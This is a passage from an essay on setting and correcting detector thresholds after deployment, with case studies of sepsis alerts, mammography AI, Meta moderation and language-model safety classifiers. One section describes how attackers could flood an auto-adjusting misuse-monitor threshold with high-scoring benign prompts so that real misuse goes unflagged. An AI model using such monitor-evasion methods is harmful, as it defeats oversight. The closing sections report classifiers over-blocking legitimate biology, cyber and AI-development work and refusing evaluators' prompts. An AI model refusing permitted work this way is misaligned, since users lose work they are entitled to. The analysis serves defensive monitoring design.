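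Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model, such as the probe's layer, its original accuracy and the geometry of the activations. For families of updates missing from the predictor's training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model missing from the training data, the predictor was barely better than the table (0.67 against 0.64). A team that can retest only 30% of its probes could catch up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops by choosing them with the predictor than with simpler methods. The team would still have to retest the others eventually, because a low predicted risk doesn't show that a probe works.

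Most of the damaged probes were easy to repair. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. In a separate test of 216 combinations, 105 needed no repair, and this realignment repaired the other 111.

The standard for a successful repair was lenient, requiring only that it recover half of the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but typical results were much better. The probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 from an original AUROC of about 0.855, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861. This suggests that fine-tuning usually moves the information a probe needs without destroying it. But both models were small, and the repair results concern ranking rather than thresholds. After realignment, the operator still has to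 score benign prompts again, set a new threshold, and check detection on the labelled harmful prompts from before the update.

### Who may change the setting

If a threshold adjusts automatically to traffic, attackers can move it. Suppose a system resets its threshold every week to flag the highest-scoring 1% of 10,000 supposedly benign cases. An attacker adds 200 strange but harmless prompts that score higher than all the others. The new threshold falls in the middle of the attacker's prompts, so the monitor no longer flags any case that scores below them.

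I would therefore let software lower a threshold, within a limit on how many users it may block, but require a person's approval to raise it. That person's main responsibility shouldn't be reducing complaints or the cost of review. They should see the estimated changes in both misses and false alarms, and the number of audited cases behind each estimate. The operator should keep the old threshold and record the reason for each change so that staff can reverse a mistake quickly.

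## Documented failures in deployed systems

Correcting a threshold after release helps only if the detector ranks cases well enough for some threshold to meet the operator's requirements. If no threshold would meet them, the problem is a ranking failure rather than a threshold failure, and the operator needs a better detector or more information about each case.

Suppose an operator wants a detector to catch at least 80% of harmful cases while flagging at most 10% of benign ones. If the scores for harmful and benign cases are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the detector needs an AUROC of at least about 0.93. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 may still flag 31% of benign cases if its threshold is too low, but raising the threshold fixes this. A detector with an AUROC of 0.63 catches only 21% of harmful cases when it flags 10% of benign ones, so no threshold meets both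 requirements.

Operators need labelled harmful and benign cases from the target conditions to tell which kind of failure they have. Hospitals often get such labels because they eventually learn which patients were ill.

### A sepsis model that ranked patients badly

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. It computes a new score every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

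Epic developed its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing records to determine who had sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician first acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals bill differently, and clinicians miss some cases. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a clinician already suspected an infection.

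Researchers at Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, about 7% of which involved sepsis. They used a definition of sepsis closer to the one US health agencies use, and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

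An alert helps most when clinicians have not yet acted. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time, and staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that each health system has to set its own. But the AUROC suggests that other thresholds would not have helped much. The first row of the table gives the measured results. The other two rows are estimates that assume normally distributed scores with an AUROC of 0.63. This assumption predicts the measured detection rate to within two percentage points.

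| Threshold | Patients without sepsis flagged | Patients with sepsis flagged | Flagged patients who have sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, as tested | 17% | 33% | 12% |
| Low enough to catch 80% | 65% | 80% | 8% |
| High enough to flag 5% of patients without sepsis | 5% | 12% | 15% |

At the higher threshold, the model would flag about 70% fewer patients, but most of those flagged would not have sepsis, and it would miss 88% of patients with sepsis.

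The sepsis model did no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). At that level of performance, any threshold flags patients with and without sepsis at about the same rate.

The model did better at some hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external evaluations. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, also with a threshold of 6. The model raised an alert in 4.9% of these visits, compared with 18% of hospital stays at Michigan. Part of this difference may arise because a patient who stays for days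 has more chances to reach the threshold. Of the patients the model flagged, 31% had sepsis, but it flagged only 41% of all patients with sepsis, and its detection rate within a six-hour window was 14.7%.

### What the second version changed

In 2022, Epic released a different kind of sepsis model that hospitals can fine-tune on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. For each health system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

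| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version ranked patients better than the old one at every site. At Michigan, it caught 60% of sepsis cases while flagging 17% of patients without sepsis. In the earlier study, the old version caught 33% at the same false-positive rate, but the two studies covered different years and defined sepsis differently.

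Even with better ranking, a threshold chosen at one hospital did not suit the other. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. With Michigan's threshold of 14, Emory would have had more false alarms. Each site had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, so a score of 30 may not mean the same thing at both.

The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count available, because the new model's scores are unreliable in that hour without one. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If we count them as misses, the model caught 42% of cases there rather than 60%.

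According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version for live predictions as of August 2025, while more than 100 still used the old one. Those on the old version can adjust the threshold, but this won't give them the new model's better ranking.

### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

The sepsis model's first version was also in use when COVID-19 reached US hospitals. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts it would generate in four health systems at a threshold of 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. The share of patients flagged on an average day rose from 9% three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after.

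Part of the increase came from a change in who was in hospital. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, and those who remained were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%. Daily alerts also rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

Nurses at the University of Michigan reported getting too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

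The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unclear from these figures whether the extra alerts reflected a threshold failure, a ranking failure or a correct response to sicker patients. A severe viral infection can produce many of the same signs as sepsis, which would raise the scores of patients who don't have sepsis. COVID-19 can also cause sepsis, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The researchers point out that even accurate alerts may have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

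The hospital would have had to review a random sample of flagged and unflagged patients during an emergency to find out. Pausing the alerts was much quicker, but it also ended any benefit from correct alerts, and nobody knows how large that benefit was.

### Breast-screening software and new equipment

In British breast screening, two specialists usually read each mammogram, and the clinic recalls a woman for more tests if they suspect cancer. Mia, an AI system from Kheiron Medical Technologies, scores each set of images from 0 to 1 and recommends a recall at 0.1117 or above. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from several manufacturers' machines, but had not evaluated it on the Hologic machine model that the screening service in Aberdeen used.

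Researchers in Aberdeen ran Mia, a breast-screening AI, on 55,916 stored screens from 2016 to 2019. At its preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Its AUROC was 0.95, so it ranked the screens well, but the threshold was far too low for these mammography machines.

Kheiron then used some of the local data, including 200 confirmed cancers, to choose a new threshold of 0.2938. When the researchers plotted monthly recalls for each machine, they found a sudden jump on four of the five, each at a different date. The image files showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% after it. Mia itself had not changed, and the first human reader's accuracy was almost the same before and after.

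Kheiron therefore set one threshold for each version of the machines' software. The table compares the results on 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used for tuning.

| Reader | Women recalled | Cancers flagged, out of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold of 0.1117 | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

Retuning removed nearly three quarters of the recalls, but Mia also flagged 21 fewer cancers. The recall rate was 13.0%, still above the British limit of 9%, though that limit applies to two readers with a third to settle disagreements. Kheiron could have raised the thresholds further, but Mia would then have missed more cancers.

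Mia scored only stored images, so no woman was recalled because of these errors. If a clinic had tuned Mia once before the upgrade and then used it in practice, the recall rate would have roughly tripled even though the AI, the threshold and the patients had not changed. An operator who watches only for updates to their own model, which can make probes stale, would miss a change like this.

Fixing the threshold also took many labels. After the upgrade, the tuning data contained so few cancers that Kheiron needed 35 more to set a stable threshold. Smaller clinics may not have enough cases to do this for each machine. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) compared general and device-specific thresholds on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. It had 130 cancers for three types of machine, an average of about 43 per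 type.

### A threshold from 2016 in a 2023 clinic

Google's breast-screening system had a similar problem in live clinics. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes its deployment at 12 London sites, in two screening services, from November 2023 to February 2024. The system ran in shadow mode, so it did not affect anyone's care.

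The researchers had set a separate threshold for each service using data from around 2016. They wanted the AI to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first human reader. The table shows the results before and after they raised the thresholds about two weeks into the trial.

| | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
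| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The first service met the target after the change, but the second was still more than five points above the first reader. The AUROC was 0.98 in both the old data and the live trial, so the failure came from the threshold.

In the old data, the system had already recalled 10.9% of women screened on the newer Hologic machine, which clinics were starting to adopt, compared with 6.3% on the older one. But the newer machine had produced only 4,692 screens and the older one 77,840, so the newer machine had little effect on the overall average. The researchers also think that human readers had become more cautious about recalling healthy women and that the mix of patients had changed.

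The AI's thresholds were corrected before anyone knew which women had cancer, using only recall rates (the share of women called back for further tests). This is risky because a real increase in cancer would also raise the recall rate. Comparing the AI with a human who read the same mammograms reduces the risk, since the human should also have recalled more women if more of them had cancer. Operators of misuse monitors could do the same by having a person or a second, independent model review a random sample of the same traffic.

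The trial was too small to measure the effect on detection precisely. Among 9,266 women, screening found 73 cancers, and the number of cases varied considerably from week to week. Kelly and colleagues expect that new thresholds can correct for moderate changes, but large changes in how machines produce images may require retraining the model.

### Meta's lower thresholds during the war in Gaza

Meta uses classifiers to remove posts that break its rules on Facebook and Instagram. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, violent and graphic posts surged, and Meta lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove content from Israel and Gaza in any language. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes this change for graphic content in *Al-Shifa Hospital*. In another decision, it found that Meta had also lowered the thresholds for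 hate speech, incitement and bullying.

Meta chose these thresholds to catch more harmful posts while it had limited capacity for human review, knowing that it would also remove more innocent ones. Under the cost rule, lowering the threshold is the right response if the only change is that more posts break the rules. But war also changes the posts that don't break the rules. The Board had noted in earlier cases that people caught up in a conflict share more graphic images to document abuses. A classifier for graphic content is likely to give such posts high scores.

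One of these posts was an Instagram video from November that showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's systems removed it. The user appealed, and Meta automatically rejected the appeal because its classifiers had rated the video as very likely to break the rules.

The rule banned videos that show internal organs outside a medical setting. After the Board took up the case, Meta said it could not be certain whether the video showed any. It said that even if it did, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the post was meant to raise awareness.

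Restoring the old threshold might not have saved this post, because the classifiers' confidence scores were high, but neither Meta nor the Board published them, so we can't be sure. The deeper problem was a ranking failure, since the classifiers did not distinguish between showing violence to condemn it and showing it for other reasons. The Board also found that Meta's automated systems did not seem to be set up to put a warning screen on a graphic video posted to condemn violence, so even if a classifier had interpreted the caption correctly, the systems would have needed an alternative to removing the post.

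Meta restored the video with a warning screen and arranged for identical copies to stay up with the same screen. It had also tried to reduce the harm from mistakes by withholding the penalties that normally follow when its systems automatically remove a copy of a known video. The Board agreed that such measures help but considered them insufficient, because the systems still remove the posts.

The lower thresholds were meant to be temporary, but Meta had not restored the old ones by 11 December, more than two months later. An operator who lowers a threshold in an emergency could set an expiry date at the same time, so that keeping the lower threshold requires a new decision.

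### Over-blocking in language models

Language model developers have acknowledged false positives more often than they have published error rates. Anthropic expected many false positives when it launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. It later had to retrain the classifier, which suggests the original did not separate ordinary health questions from dangerous requests well enough. Even after that improvement, Anthropic sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

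Some of these requests may be impossible to classify from their text. Someone who wants to make a live vaccine has to grow the same pathogen as someone who wants to spread the disease, and if their requests are identical, no threshold can separate them.

OpenAI describes the same difficulty in cybersecurity. A request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from the code's owner or from an attacker, and OpenAI acknowledges that its restrictions have hindered legitimate work. It responded with a pilot programme that gives trusted defenders access to its most capable models. Anthropic has a similar programme for life scientists. Both programmes add information about the user that a classifier can't get from the request, but they depend on how well each company checks who its users are.

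In another failure, Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against requests to help develop advanced language models. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong tradeoff, apologised, and said it would make these safeguards visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it to find out what gets through. A hidden one can target requests more narrowly, which Anthropic said had allowed it to launch quickly with very few false positives. The best threshold can therefore depend on whether attackers find out when they have reached it, even if the classifier and the traffic stay the same.

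*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards made it refuse some test prompts or pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If a tester counts Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's, the results will mix the two models.

### Which failures become public

Nurses and users complain about false alarms, but few people report a miss that helped them. The cases above come from this uneven record, so we can't use them to estimate how common each kind of failure is.

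Even complaints are hard to interpret. PBS reported that daily appeals to the Oversight Board related to the Middle East and North Africa almost tripled in the weeks after 7 October. Wrongful removals probably contributed, but people were also posting more about the war, and the figure doesn't show how many appeals were justified.

Complaints can make a worse setting look better. Suppose a monitor handles a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It flags 1% of the benign requests and misses 30% of the harmful ones. One in twenty people who are wrongly blocked complains, and one miss in a hundred comes to light. The operator then raises the threshold to halve the false alarms. If the scores for benign and harmful requests are normally distributed with equal variance, complaints fall from about 500 to 250, while misses rise from 300 to about 390. The number of misses that come to light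 rises only from three to about four.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 9,990 | 4,995 |
| Complaints | about 500 | about 250 |
| Misses | 300 | 392 |
| Misses that come to light | 3 | about 4 |

The monitor now misses 92 more harmful requests, but the operator sees only half as many complaints and one more known miss, which could easily be chance. This may be the right choice if false alarms are a serious enough problem, but the operator can't weigh them against the misses without estimating how many misses went unreported.

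Screening programmes can identify some of the cancers they missed, because women with missed cancers often return with symptoms or have the cancer found at their next screening. Kelly and colleagues tested Google's system on past mammograms from 115,973 women and followed their records for 39 months. The system flagged 91% of the cancers that the original screening had found. When the researchers included cancers found later, the detection rate at the same threshold fell to 54%. Some of the later cancers would not have been visible on the earlier images, so not all of them were avoidable misses. But a study without the follow-up records would have reported only the higher rate.

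Hospital records are incomplete too. The 2026 evaluation of the second version of Epic's sepsis model counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so it would not count untreated sepsis as a miss.

For language models, outsiders usually have to search for misses, as the Amazon researchers did with Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. A developer may also have good reasons not to publish a bypass that still works. Some false alarms also stay private because developers find them before release, as Anthropic did with the prototype that refused 44% of traffic.

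When a safeguard is hidden, developers can't even rely on complaints to reveal its mistakes, because users who don't know that a classifier has acted can't report its errors. Few complaints may mean that the safeguard rarely makes mistakes or that users rarely notice them. The developer can tell which only by reviewing a sample of the flagged requests.
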